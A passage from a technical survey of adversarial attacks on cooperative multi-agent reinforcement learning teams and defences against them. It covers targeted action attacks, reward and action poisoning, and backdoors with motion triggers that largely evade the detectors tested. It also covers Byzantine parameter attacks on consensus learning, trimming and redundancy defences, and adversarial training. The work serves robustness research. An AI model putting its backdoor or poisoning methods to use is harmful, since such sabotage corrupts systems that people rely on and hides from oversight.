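The temperature T is 0.5, and a lower value would concentrate the attacks on the steps with the largest estimated losses. During tests, a second Transformer predicts the losses directly, which saves computation.

One example comes from MMM, a map where a medivac heals the other units. After the first attack, Lee and colleagues used the score to select the medivac, a unit guarding the victim and two units shooting at the victim's attackers. With all four disrupted, the victim died. When the researchers instead selected the four agents whose observations were closest to the victim's, they missed the medivac and the guard, and the victim survived.

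### Can the gradient identify who will help?

The team does not learn during the attack. Teammates respond because they observe a changed situation, so the gradient is only an indirect guess at what they will do. With VDN, it contains no information about who helps whom. The teammates' terms cancel in the difference, leaving

ΔQ_tot = Q_i(a_i) − Q_i(b_i)

and the slope with respect to every teammate's value is zero. If one differentiates only the value after the attack, every teammate gets the same slope, whichever agent the adversary attacked. Their scores may still differ, but only because of how close together each agent's own action values are.

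In QMIX, the slopes differ between agents and can depend on other agents' values, so the score can contain some information about the victim. However, it mainly reflects the weight the mixer gives an agent's value. Agents with more weight may often be the ones able to help, as in the MMM example, but the method does not test this directly.

### Win rates against earlier attacks

The main competing attack was EGA (evolutionary generation of attackers), which uses a varied population of adversaries. Each adversary chooses when to attack and which agent to target, then makes the victim take the action to which the victim's own network assigns the lowest value. The table gives the average percentage of battles won by undefended teams on six SMAC maps.

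| Attack | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 95.6 | 98.4 |
| Random steps, agents and actions | 78.6 | 77.8 | 62.3 |
| EGA | 69.6 | 73.8 | 57.2 |
| Wolfpack | 39.4 | 44.1 | 33.1 |

Lee and colleagues gave every attack the same number of steps in which to interfere. However, EGA disrupts one agent per step, while Wolfpack disrupts m agents in each of its three follow-up steps. A burst therefore overrides 1 + 3m actions in four steps. With the settings that Lee and colleagues list, the comparison for QMIX looks like this:

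| Map | Follow-up victims (m) | Actions overridden per step | Battles won under EGA (%) | Battles won under Wolfpack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 1 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 1 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 1.75 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| 8m | 3 | 2.5 | 71.2 | 11.4 |
| 1c3s5z | 4 | 3.25 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| MMM | 4 | 3.25 | 70.6 | 10.4 |

The two attacks could override the same number of actions only on the first two maps, 3m and 3s_vs_3z. Wolfpack was much stronger than EGA on 3m but no stronger on 3s_vs_3z. VDN shows the same pattern, with win rates of 54.5% under EGA and 20.5% under Wolfpack on 3m, and 94.5% and 91.5% on 3s_vs_3z. For QPLEX, the differences on both maps are small compared with the variation between training runs. Against QMIX, Wolfpack's largest advantages over EGA were on 8m and MMM, where it could override two to three times as many actions, so the averages probably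 overstate the benefit of choosing victims and moments well.

### Where the extra damage comes from

Lee and colleagues choose harmful actions by minimising Q_tot instead of the agent's own value. With VDN and QMIX, minimising either value picks the same action, except when there are ties. Any gain their attack has over one that minimises individual values must therefore come from how many agents it targets, which ones, or when.

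QPLEX provides a rough check because its weights depend on the joint action, so the two rules can give different target actions. If minimising Q_tot produced better target actions, one might expect Wolfpack's advantage over EGA to be larger with QPLEX. It was smaller, at 24 percentage points compared with 30 for both QMIX and VDN, although the QPLEX teams were already doing worse under EGA, so their performance had less room to fall.

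The ablations, in which Lee and colleagues replaced one part of the attack at a time, also suggest that victims and timing matter. They used QMIX teams on 8m and MMM:

- Selecting the follow-up victims by the distance between observations weakened the attack.
- Starting at random steps also weakened it.
- Selecting both the follow-up victims and the steps at random weakened it considerably, although the adversary could still attack as many agents.
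- Selecting the *first* victim by the lowest Q_tot, instead of at random, strengthened the attack slightly at most, and only on MMM.

The third result is the best evidence that Wolfpack does more than override extra actions. The fourth is evidence that using Q_tot to find the most important agent does not help much. The choice of first victim may matter less here because the attack then disrupts several of its teammates.

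It is still uncertain how much the joint value function contributes to the timing of attacks. With VDN, the adversary could calculate each agent's contribution to the loss from that agent's own network. With QMIX, it needs the mixer to compare losses in different states, but Lee and colleagues did not compare their planner with one that ignored the mixer. Such a comparison would show whether the joint value function improves the timing or whether any reasonable sign of an important moment, such as the start of heavy fighting, would work as well.

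### Choosing by influence instead of value

*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) uses white-box access to attack teams that exchange messages, choosing which messages to alter, which agent to target and when. Its method is inspired by Jacobian-based saliency, which measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to each input. Among earlier attacks, RTCA chooses its victims and Wolfpack chooses both victims and moments, though neither attacks messages. The paper therefore overstates its novelty when it says that no earlier work on multi-agent attacks had addressed where, whom and when to attack.

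A later attack from some of the Wolfpack researchers uses no value estimates. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* randomly splits the team into two groups and stops each from observing the other. It also sometimes replaces one group's actions with those that share the least information with the other group's actions. On 8m this made marines retreat, and on MMM it drove the medivac away from the units it should have healed. Attacks that minimised value often made units move back and forth instead, which the paper attributes to QMIX's unreliable values for actions other than the best one. The new attack did more damage than conventional ones on a foraging task and SMACv2. However, it could alter both observations and actions, so the advantage may not come entirely from measuring influence.

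### Steering teammates through one controlled agent

The adversary can also use teammates' responses instead of blocking them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, control one agent throughout and train it to lead the others into harmful behaviour. In their attack, AMI, the adversary cannot choose its victim or directly alter any agent's observations. The other agents see what the controlled agent does and react to it.

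An obvious measure of influence is the mutual information between the adversary's action and a teammate's next action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Writing x for the adversary's action and y_i for teammate i's next action, it is

I(x; y_i) = H(y_i) − H(y_i | x)

where H measures uncertainty and both terms also take the state and the teammates' current actions as given. Li and colleagues found that this made a poor training objective. The adversary can reduce the second term by adapting to its teammates, so that its actions predict theirs without changing them. AMI therefore drops that term and rewards the adversary for moving each teammate towards a chosen target action.

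It does this with three learned parts:

1. A prediction network learns how teammates' next actions depend on the state and everyone's current actions.
2. A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", sees the full state and proposes a harmful target action for each teammate.
3. The adversary earns r + λI, where r is its ordinary reward for harming the team, I measures how closely the teammates' predicted actions match the targets, and λ sets the importance of influence.

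After training, the attack needs only the adversary's policy, which acts on its own observations. On the SMAC map 10m_vs_11m, the adversary caused some teammates to arrive late and others to spread their fire over several enemies. AMI beat the other attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, including six robot-control tasks. Li and colleagues also tested it on ten small robots that had learned to gather in one place. Only AMI lured a robot away from the main group to join the adversary, and its advantage over each of the other attacks was statistically significant in ten real-world trials.

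In the ablations, on one SMAC map and one robot-control task, both the one-way measure and the targets made the attack stronger. On the robot-control task, putting the discarded term back made AMI weaker than an adversary that learned to harm the team without an influence reward. Setting λ too high also reduced the damage.

AMI needs a simulator that provides the full state and a reward for harming the team, but it does not need the team's joint value function, policies or rewards. It trains its own value functions for the adversary and the oracle. All the tested teams were trained with MAPPO, so the results cannot show whether agents trained without a centralised critic would be harder to steer.

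## Corrupting value estimates during training

The attacks so far target a team that has finished learning. An adversary who interferes earlier can change what the team learns, and may not need to be present after deployment. There are three main ways to do this:

- *Poisoning.* The adversary alters rewards, actions or stored experience, and the algorithm fits its estimates to false data.
- *Backdoors.* The adversary trains one team member to behave normally until it observes a particular signal, and then to sabotage the team.
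- *False parameters.* In some teams there is no central trainer, and each agent averages its critic's parameters with those of its neighbours. A malicious participant can send parameters that serve its own ends.

### How a false reward spreads

Many algorithms store past experience in a shared buffer and learn from it repeatedly, so one false entry can affect every agent. How far the error spreads depends on the form of the joint value function. Suppose a fixed dataset for the climbing game contains all nine joint actions equally often. An adversary changes the recorded payoff from −30 to 1 for (B, A), where the row agent plays B and the column agent plays A.

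A function with a separate value for each joint action would have one wrong value, and (A, A) would still rank first, at 11. The adversary would have to record a payoff above 11 for (B, A) to make the team choose it.

With VDN, a false payoff of 1 is enough. The row agent's averages for A, B and C become −19/3, 14/3 and 5/3, so it prefers B. The column agent's become 4, −23/3 and 11/3, so it prefers A. The team plays (B, A) and loses 30. In general, raising one payoff in a three-by-three table by Δ changes the additive estimates as follows:

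- the altered cell rises by 5Δ/9;
- the other four cells in its row and column rise by 2Δ/9;
- the remaining four cells fall by Δ/9.

However, two independent learners that averaged the same data would make the same mistake, because VDN's terms differ from those averages only by constants. New experience would help both VDN and the independent learners. Once the column agent regularly played A, the row agent would learn that A yields 11 when both agents play it, unless the adversary falsified that payoff too.

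A different attack does depend on the joint value function, because it feeds false action values to the central manager that QMIX can use in training. VDN could use such a manager too. Suppose that agent 1 has a good action that earns the team 5 and a bad one that earns 1. Training adjusts agent 1's values until

Q_1(a_1) + Q_2 = reward

If a Byzantine agent 2 always reports a value of 10, agent 1's values settle at −5 for the good action and −9 for the bad one, so it still prefers the good action. But if agent 2 reports 10 after the good action and 0 after the bad one, the values settle at −5 and 1, and agent 1 learns to prefer the bad action. The false report does harm only if it varies with agent 1's action. An independent learner would never use the report, and a trainer that computed all the values itself would not need it. This is only a calculation, and neither the poisoning theorems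 nor the backdoor experiments below test such an attack.

### Imposing a policy by altering rewards and actions

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* considers an adversary who can replace the agents' actions before they reach the environment and the rewards before they reach the agents. The adversary aims to make the agents learn a target policy π†.

The agents play a game with finitely many states and actions, in episodes of H steps. Each agent has its own reward between 0 and 1. A cooperative team is the special case in which all agents share the same reward. The agents look for an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They do not need a central critic.

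The paper measures an attack by its *loss*, the number of times agents depart from the target policy, and its *cost*, the total change to actions and rewards. An attack is "efficient and successful" if both grow more slowly than the total number of steps, T. Agents under such an attack eventually follow the target policy at nearly every step, so the adversary must almost never interfere when they do and must instead make the alternatives look worse.

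An adversary that can change only the agents' actions fails if the target is the worst outcome. In the climbing game, it cannot teach the team to play (A, B), which gives a reward of −30, because no replacement action gives a lower reward. The paper proves that changing actions can work if every state has a joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. When any agent deviates from the target, the adversary substitutes either the target joint action or the worse one, and it chooses the target with higher probability when more agents complied. With two agents, that probability is 1/2 if neither complied and 3/4 if one did. If both complied, the adversary changes nothing, so each agent does better by complying.

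**Changing only rewards.** Here the paper requires the average false reward to stay between 0 and 1, since values outside that range would be easy to detect. Suppose that the target policy earns 0.1 per step in one state and 0.9 in another, and that deviating takes the agents from the first to the second. The adversary can cut the reward for deviating to 0. But it cannot remove the later rewards of 0.9 without interfering while the agents comply. Reward changes do work if the target's rewards are high enough to allow a large penalty. At step h, a deviating agent then receives

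R_i(s, π†(s)) − η − (H − h) · Δ_R

where η is a small margin and Δ_R is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. The last term cancels anything the agent could gain later by deviating now.

**Changing both.** Both conditions are strict, so the paper combines the two tools. Whenever an agent deviates, the adversary replaces its action with the target action and its reward with 0. Deviating then has no effect on the environment and earns nothing. If the target policy always earns a positive reward, it becomes the only equilibrium, and

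loss ≤ m · Reg(T) / R_min, and cost ≤ 2m · Reg(T) / R_min

Here m is the number of agents and R_min is the smallest reward that the target policy gives any agent. Reg(T) is an upper bound on each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If regret grows with the square root of T, training for a hundred times as many steps raises the bound on the cost only tenfold. The bounds are also lower for agents that learn well, because they stop choosing the alternatives sooner.

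The mixed attack needs a target policy but no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. An adversary without a target policy can first explore by taking over all the agents' actions. The paper shows that exploring for K^(2/3) of K episodes keeps both loss and cost at the order of K^(2/3) against V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately.

These results show that poisoning can work without a joint value function, but one might make it easier in a team with a single reward. In such a team, the adversary could not punish one agent's deviation separately, but it could set the team reward to 0 whenever any agent deviated from the target joint action. Independent learners might then miss the target, because when two agents deviate, neither gains by switching to its target action alone. An algorithm that maximised the joint value over all the agents' actions would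 find the target, since it would be the only joint action with a positive reward.

### A backdoor in one agent

A backdoor is a hidden response that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) put one into a single marine on the SMAC map 8m in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The adversary in their scenario is either a participant who supplies one of the agents or a contractor who trains the team. The adversary starts with a fully trained team, freezes every agent but one, and retrains that one.

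The trigger is a sequence of movements by an enemy unit that the adversary controls. Over five time steps, the enemy moves west and east between distances of about 8.9 and 6.2 units from the marine, while staying almost level with it. No single position looks unusual, but the agent can recognise the sequence because its network remembers earlier observations.

For 20 steps after the trigger, the retraining replaces the team reward R with

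r = (1 − λ) · (R_max + R_min − R) + λ · I

The first part inverts the reward within its usual range, so that the best outcome for the team becomes the worst for the backdoored agent. The second part, I, counts the teammates whose next action changes because of what the backdoored agent did. To measure I, Yu and colleagues let the agent act normally, record its teammates' next actions, rewind the simulator, and let the agent act maliciously from the same point. They include the trigger in only 5% of training episodes.

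With λ at 0.5, the attack's success rate, measured as the relative fall in win rate, was 91.6% against VDN and 90.7% against QMIX. The VDN team's win rate fell from 95.6% to about 8%, and the QMIX team's from 96.8% to about 9%. The marine typically left the fight but stayed within sight, and some teammates followed it or stopped shooting. Without the trigger, both teams' win rates stayed within 4% of their original levels.

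The reversed reward caused most of the damage. Used alone, it had a success rate of 79.1% against VDN and 69.0% against QMIX, while the influence term alone reached only 13.2% and 11.2%. Changing teammates' actions is evidently not enough, since many changes do no harm.

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to more maps and to MAPPO. It rewards the agent for bringing its teammates' observations closer to a "failure observation", rather than reversing the reward. The failure observation is taken from the recorded step with the lowest team reward. This is a loose definition of failure in SMAC, because a step on which the team does no damage appears to earn 0, the same as a defeat, so the chosen observation could come from a quiet moment. The method still worked well, as measured by the percentage of battles won.

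| Map | Algorithm | Original team | Backdoored team, no trigger | Backdoored team, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8 | 93.5 | 4.6 |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3 | 95.2 | 0 |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5 | 94.1 | 13.2 |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1 | 93.6 | 4.3 |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 |

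The success rates were 95–100% against VDN and QMIX and 81–87% against MAPPO. Fang and colleagues conclude that MAPPO is somewhat more robust, but its critic may have little to do with the difference. The MAPPO teams also lost slightly more than the others when the trigger was absent, so the retraining may have worked less well on them. The retraining reuses stored episodes, which suits VDN and QMIX, whereas MAPPO normally learns from fresh experience.

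It is also unclear how much of the damage requires careful training. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on 2s3z, a QMIX team won 3.4% of battles when one Stalker acted at random, close to the 1.9% under BLAST. The comparison is rough because the Stalker acted at random for the whole battle, while the backdoored agent misbehaved only after the trigger. Neither backdoor paper tests an agent that acts at random once triggered.

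The backdoor's main advantage is that it is hard to find. Fang and colleagues tried two detectors that look for unusual patterns inside a network, and both failed to separate triggered samples from clean ones. A third, BIRD, which searches for inputs that make the reward collapse, detected the backdoor in two of nine combinations of map and algorithm. These methods rely on the bad behaviour coinciding with the trigger, but here it comes afterwards.

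### Whether backdoors corrupt the joint value

Neither of these attacks needs to corrupt the joint value function from which the teammates learned. The teammates have finished learning before the attack begins, and their policies never change. Both attacks use the altered reward only to retrain one agent. Joint training matters because it produced the teammates' habits, which the backdoored agent then learns to exploit. Independent learners have habits too, and Fang and colleagues expect BLAST to work against any cooperative algorithm because it does not change the original training.

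An adversary could corrupt the joint value by inserting a backdoor while the whole team is learning. Fang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, MARNet, that comes closer to this. It changes the *team* reward and puts backdoors into every agent. If a VDN or QMIX team learned from such a reward, the false values would enter the shared target, and the joint value function would assign high values to harmful joint actions whenever the trigger appeared.

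### One agent that refuses to average

Some teams learn a joint value function without a central trainer. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied teams in which every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions but only its own reward. The team wants to maximise the average of these private rewards. Each agent keeps one set of parameters for a critic and another for predicting the team's average reward. At every step, it does the following:

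1. It adjusts both sets of parameters to fit its own latest reward.
2. It sends the results to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.
4. It uses its predictions to improve its policy.

If every agent follows the procedure and the averaging gives agents equal influence overall, the critics converge to an estimate of the team's value. Averaging thus lets each agent learn about rewards it never observes.

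The adversary in this study skips only the third step. It learns from its own reward, which it may have made up, and ignores what its neighbours send. Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's critic then converges to the adversary's value function. The other agents therefore learn policies that maximise the adversary's objective, at least locally.

For example, suppose two honest agents hold 0 and 2, and a third agent always sends 10. In each round, the honest agents replace their numbers with the average of all three. After one round, both hold (0 + 2 + 10)/3 = 4. After the next, they hold (4 + 4 + 10)/3 = 6, then about 7.3, moving a third of the remaining distance towards 10 each round. If the third agent had also averaged, all three would have reached 4 after one round and stayed there.

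The honest agents also keep learning from their own rewards, which pulls them back. Suppose that their rewards support values of 0 and 2, and that before each round of averaging each agent moves a fraction α of the way towards its own value. They then settle at

x = (10 + 2α) / (1 + 2α)

which is 8.5 for α = 0.1 and about 9.8 for α = 0.01. The theorem assumes that learning rates shrink towards zero, as proofs of convergence usually require, so the pull eventually disappears. With a fixed learning rate the adversary's control would be incomplete, though still strong.

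An adversary can corrupt value estimates without making extreme claims. With repeated averaging, it can move the average to 10 by continuing to send 10. If a trusted trainer instead averaged one report from each agent, a report of 10 would move the average only to 4, and the adversary would have to report 28 to move it to 10.

The proof covers a single adversary that sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. It also assumes that the agents are connected on average over time and that the critics are linear, which means they multiply a fixed list of features by learned weights. Figura and colleagues also ran a test with neural networks, in which five agents on a 6×6 grid each had to reach their own destination without colliding. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their destinations if everyone cooperated, but if one was an adversary, only that agent reached its destination.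 The adversary's reward depended on its own position and collisions, so a critic trained towards that reward did little to steer the other agents to their destinations.

The shared value estimate causes this weakness. An agent that learned only from its private reward would be immune to false parameters, but it could not learn what was good for the team.

### Discarding extreme values

A common defence is for each agent to discard the most extreme values it receives. To tolerate H Byzantine agents, each agent discards up to H of the largest values above its own and up to H of the smallest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value.

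In the example with three agents and H = 1, the agent holding 0 discards 10 and averages 0 and 2. The agent holding 2 discards both 10 and 0, so it keeps its own value. The table shows what happens as they continue.

| Round | Honest agents with plain averaging | Honest agents with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 4 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 1.5 and 2 |
| 3 | 7.3 and 7.3 | 1.75 and 2 |
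| Eventually | 10 and 10 | 2 and 2 |

Trimming keeps both agents between 0 and 2, but they settle at 2 rather than at their average of 1. If the adversary sent −10 instead, they would settle at 0. The adversary can no longer pull the agents outside the range of honest values, but it still influences where they settle within it.

A Byzantine agent can also send different values to different neighbours. If it sends −10 to the agent holding 0 and 10 to the agent holding 2, each honest agent discards both the false value and the other honest agent's value, so they stay at 0 and 2 forever.

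Larger networks can prevent this deadlock if they have enough links. The usual condition is that the network is (2H + 1)-robust. A network is ζ-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with ζ or more neighbours outside its own group. For H = 1 this requires at least five agents, even if every agent is linked to every other. In such a network, the same split attack fails against four honest agents holding 0, 0, 2 and 2. Each can discard only one value from the other pair, so after one round they hold 2/3, 2/3, 4/3 and 4/3, and continue to converge.

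### Why critics need more than trimmed parameters

Trimming each of a critic's many parameters separately can fail even when the same rule works for single numbers. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents, who earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They predict the average reward as a + b·s, where s is the state, so the correct parameters are a = 2 and b = −4. A Byzantine agent always sends a = 5 and b = −10.

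In the simulation, the honest agents' estimate for state 0 rose above 3, the highest reward that any of them receives there. In state 1, an agent's prediction error should move both parameters in the same direction. When agents trim the parameters separately, parameter a can follow the agent with the highest reward while parameter b follows the agent with the lowest. Each parameter stays within an acceptable range, but together they do not match any honest agent's experience.

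Their remedy makes each neighbour's message count as a single number. Let f be the list of features for the current state, w_i agent i's parameters and w̃_j the parameters that neighbour j sends. Agent i estimates the prediction error that would explain j's message:

e_ij = f · (w̃_j − w_i) / (α · ‖f‖²)

It trims and averages these errors, then uses the result to update its own parameters, so the Byzantine agent can only propose one error at a time and cannot change individual parameters.

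Suppose the honest agents in the example have the correct parameters and α is 0.05. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1 in both states. The Byzantine message implies an error of 60 in state 0 and −30 in state 1, so the honest agents discard it. Some bias remains because an agent may also discard an honest value at the opposite extreme. In state 0, the second agent discards 60 and −1 and averages 0 and 1, which raises its estimate. By the same arithmetic, the team's estimate for state 0 should settle between 2 and 3, which is too high but within the honest range.

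The example has four agents in all, one fewer than the robustness condition requires for H = 1. It shows how separate trimming can fail, but not that it fails in a network that meets the condition.

For linear critics, Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' parameters converge to a common bounded value, and that their policies converge to within a bounded distance of a local optimum. The guarantee has several conditions:

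- The network contains at most H Byzantine agents. The abstract words this more loosely, as at most H among each honest agent's neighbours.
- The network is (2H + 1)-robust.
- The Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing, and they change more slowly than the honest agents' critics learn.

The optimum is the best that the honest agents can do *given* how the Byzantine agents behave, which may be much worse than what a fully honest team could achieve. The third condition is also strong, since a capable adversary could keep changing its behaviour. It restricts only what the adversary does in the environment, so the adversary can still send arbitrary messages. A version for neural networks applies the new rule only to the last layer. The earlier layers still use ordinary trimming, and the proof does not cover them.

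### What Byzantine agents make impossible to learn

The 2021 method guarantees only an approximate answer, and no method can generally guarantee an exact one against Byzantine agents. Lee and Panagou cite an earlier result on this limit in two 2026 papers. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* says the result shows that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when such agents are present. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* describes it more narrowly, as showing that the honest agents' average reward generally cannot be evaluated exactly.

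To illustrate the narrower statement, suppose that three agents report private rewards of 0, 2 and 10, and that one may be lying. The honest average is 1 if the third agent is lying and 6 if the first is. The agent that holds 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can give it the correct average in both.

An agent can choose the best action without knowing its exact value, so the broader statement does not always follow. If one action is better under both averages, the uncertainty does no harm. But if the best action depends on which average is correct, the agent cannot tell which action to choose.

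### Exact learning when only messages can be false

In both papers, Lee and Panagou avoid the impossibility by weakening the adversary. They assume that every agent is honest and that the adversary can only alter or block a limited number of messages between agents. In the actor-critic method, FRAC-MARL, the limit is F messages per time step.

Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on to their own neighbours. An agent may then receive the same parameters by several routes, and it accepts them only if enough copies agree. If F = 1 and two agents have three routes between them, the adversary can corrupt only one of the three copies, so an agent that requires two identical copies will accept the true parameters and reject the false version.

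The network must also ensure that acceptance is mutual. If agent 1 used agent 2's parameters but not the reverse, some agents would have more influence on the average than others, which would bias the result. Lee and Panagou therefore define (r, r′)-redundancy. Every pair of agents must have either at least r routes of one or two links between them or at most r′, and the pairs with at least r routes must connect the whole network. FRAC-MARL requires

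r > 2F and r′ = r − 2F − 1, with a threshold of r − F matching copies

Pairs with at least r routes then always accept each other's parameters, and the other pairs never do.

One way to build such a network is to choose r agents and link each of them to everyone else. For ten agents and F = 1, three central agents are enough, and this uses 24 of the 45 possible links. The number of operations needed to check whether an existing network meets the condition grows at most as the cube of the number of agents, but no efficient general method is known for checking the robustness condition that trimming needs.

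Lee and Panagou prove that FRAC-MARL's linear critics converge to the same values they would have reached without an attack. The policies converge to a locally stable solution of the attack-free learning process, as they do under the ordinary algorithm. These results hold even if the adversary's behaviour never settles down, as long as the adversary stays within its limit.

FRAC-MARL was tested with neural networks on ten simulated robots that had to form a circle around a landmark. The adversary altered one or two messages at a time on links to one of the agents. Over five training runs per setting, FRAC-MARL matched the reward of a team that was not attacked. Ordinary averaging, trimmed averaging and the 2021 projection method all settled at lower rewards. The networks met the projection method's robustness condition, so the comparison was fair in that respect. However, it used only the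 type of attack that FRAC-MARL was designed to stop.

The second paper applies the same idea to a method in which agents exchange a separate value for each state and action instead of the parameters of a critic. It proves that all agents learn the optimal values, a stronger result than reaching a locally stable solution. The adversary can attack F links in each of two communication rounds, and an agent accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 matching copies. The method requires the agents to try every action in every state infinitely often, so it suits only small problems. Passing on every neighbour's values also adds considerable communication in densely connected teams.

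Despite their titles, neither paper's method protects against the stubborn agent that motivated this line of work. If an agent sends 10 to all its neighbours, matching copies of 10 arrive by every route, so the other agents accept the value and drift towards 10 as before. The methods are useful when developers trust the agents but not the links between them. Digital signatures would also let honest agents detect altered messages, but not recover messages that the adversary blocked. If an agent may be malicious, trimming and projection are more relevant, though their guarantees are weaker.

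## Training the team against an adversary

Trimming and matching copies protect the parameters that agents exchange while they learn, but they don't protect against a teammate that misbehaves in the environment after deployment. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the team during learning so that the agents also experience unreliable teammates. The methods differ mainly in how strong the adversary is and how often it interferes. The team learns little from a weak adversary, but one that is too strong can make the agents overcautious or stop them from learning at all.

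### Minimax training

The strictest version assumes that every teammate will do its worst. Agent i chooses the action with the best worst case:

maximise over a_i the value of [ min Q(s, a_i, a_−i) ], with the minimum over the teammates' actions

In the climbing game, the worst outcome is −30 for A and for B but 0 for C, so each agent plays C to guarantee at least 0. Two honest agents then earn 5 instead of the 11 for (A, A), even if the chance of an agent being compromised is extremely small.

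Li, Wu and colleagues applied the minimax rule to MADDPG in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2019). Their algorithm, M3DDPG, works with continuous actions, so it cannot look up the worst case in a table, and searching for it at every update would take too long. Instead, it takes the other agents' actions and moves each of them one step down the slope of agent i's critic:

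a*_j = a_j − α · ∂Q_i/∂a_j, for every other agent j

The algorithm then improves agent i's actor as if the others had played these shifted actions. It shifts the actions in the critic's learning targets in the same way. With α = 0, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. A larger α is meant to prepare the agent for greater harm, but the slope describes the critic only near the current actions, so a long step may not produce more harmful ones. Li and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They also fixed the length of the step, because training became unstable when the length varied with the steepness of the slope.

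### What one gradient step can miss

Suppose the critic's value is 10 − 4y², where y is a teammate's action between −1 and 1, and the teammate currently plays y = 0.1. A single gradient step with α = 0.1 moves y to 0.18 and lowers the value from 9.96 to 9.87. But the teammate could lower it to 6 by playing 1 or −1, so the agent prepares for a loss of 0.09 when it could lose 3.96. *ROMAX* (2021) notes that in general the single step gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value, so the true worst case may be lower.

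The step may be least informative when a cooperative team is well trained. A teammate that has learned its best action is often near a maximum of the shared value, where the slope is almost zero. Fixing the step's length keeps the disturbance from disappearing, but small errors in the critic may then determine the step's direction.

M3DDPG is also affected by the critic's errors, which are larger for joint actions that the team has tried less often, because the critic has less data on them. A short step stays close to joint actions that the team has tried, but it prepares the agents only for small deviations and misses the more harmful ones that a longer step would reach.

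Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four particle tasks, each with a cooperative group and one opponent. In every task, the group earned the most reward when it had trained with M3DDPG and its opponent had trained with MADDPG. They then froze each group and trained a new opponent solely to lower its reward. The M3DDPG groups again earned more than the MADDPG groups in all four tasks. This test is demanding because the new opponent could adapt to the finished group. However, the opponent was outside the team, so the test does not measure what happens when a teammate turns hostile.

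M3DDPG is still used as a baseline. In the SAJA experiments, Guo and colleagues used a version with one shared critic and a step scaled by 0.001, while the attacks could change each action by up to 0.05. Unless the critic's gradient was large, the team trained on much smaller disturbances than it later faced. This may be why the defended MADDPG team earned about the same reward under attack as the undefended one.

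### Adversaries drawn from within the team

M3DDPG treats each agent as the only honest member of its team. If no agent can do the job alone, it has almost no successes to learn from. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, proposed varying the number of adversaries instead. Their method, RADAR, gives every agent an honest policy and an adversarial one, and trains them as follows:

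1. Draw the share of adversaries at random between 0 and 1.
2. For each of ten episodes, choose that share of the agents at random to use their adversarial policies, while the others use their honest ones.
3. Update either the honest or the adversarial policies, alternating between rounds.

The adversaries' reward is the negative of the honest agents' reward, so they learn to do as much harm as they can.

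RADAR learns a separate sum of values for each side. With n agents, of which n_h are honest, and a return of G for the honest side, the targets are

Σ Q_i = (n_h/n) · G over the honest agents, and Σ Q_j = −(n_h/n) · G over the adversaries

The factor n_h/n keeps episodes with few adversaries, where returns are usually higher, from dominating the training.

A single sum of all the agents' values cannot be used to train both sides. Their rewards cancel, so the total is always zero, and the network could fit it perfectly by giving every agent a value of zero. A monotone mixer trained on the honest side's return would also fail. Q_tot never falls when an agent's own value rises, so an adversary that maximised its own value would help the team. The adversary could pick its lowest-valued action instead, but the same values would then have to describe both an agent that goes on to cooperate and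 one that continues its sabotage. Phan and colleagues chose addition over QMIX because a sum works with any number of agents and is easy to rescale.

Phan and colleagues tested RADAR on two grid tasks. In one, 4 or 8 predators hunt randomly moving prey, and a capture requires a second predator nearby. In the other, 4 or 16 agents move through a factory to complete their lists of jobs without blocking one another. Each method had 20 training runs of 40,000 episodes. During training, they regularly tested each team by replacing part of it with agents from separate runs. The replacements were either cooperative agents, which made up half of the team, or adversaries, which made up a quarter, half or three quarters. The main measure was the worst result over all these tests.

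RADAR clearly had the best worst-case performance in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the smaller predator task, three methods that trained without adversaries did about as well. When the replacement agents were cooperative, RADAR was slightly behind those methods in three settings and ahead of them in the 16-agent factory. M3DDPG came last throughout, but it needs continuous actions and is poorly suited to grid tasks with discrete moves. The test adversaries came from versions of RADAR, which may have given RADAR an advantage.

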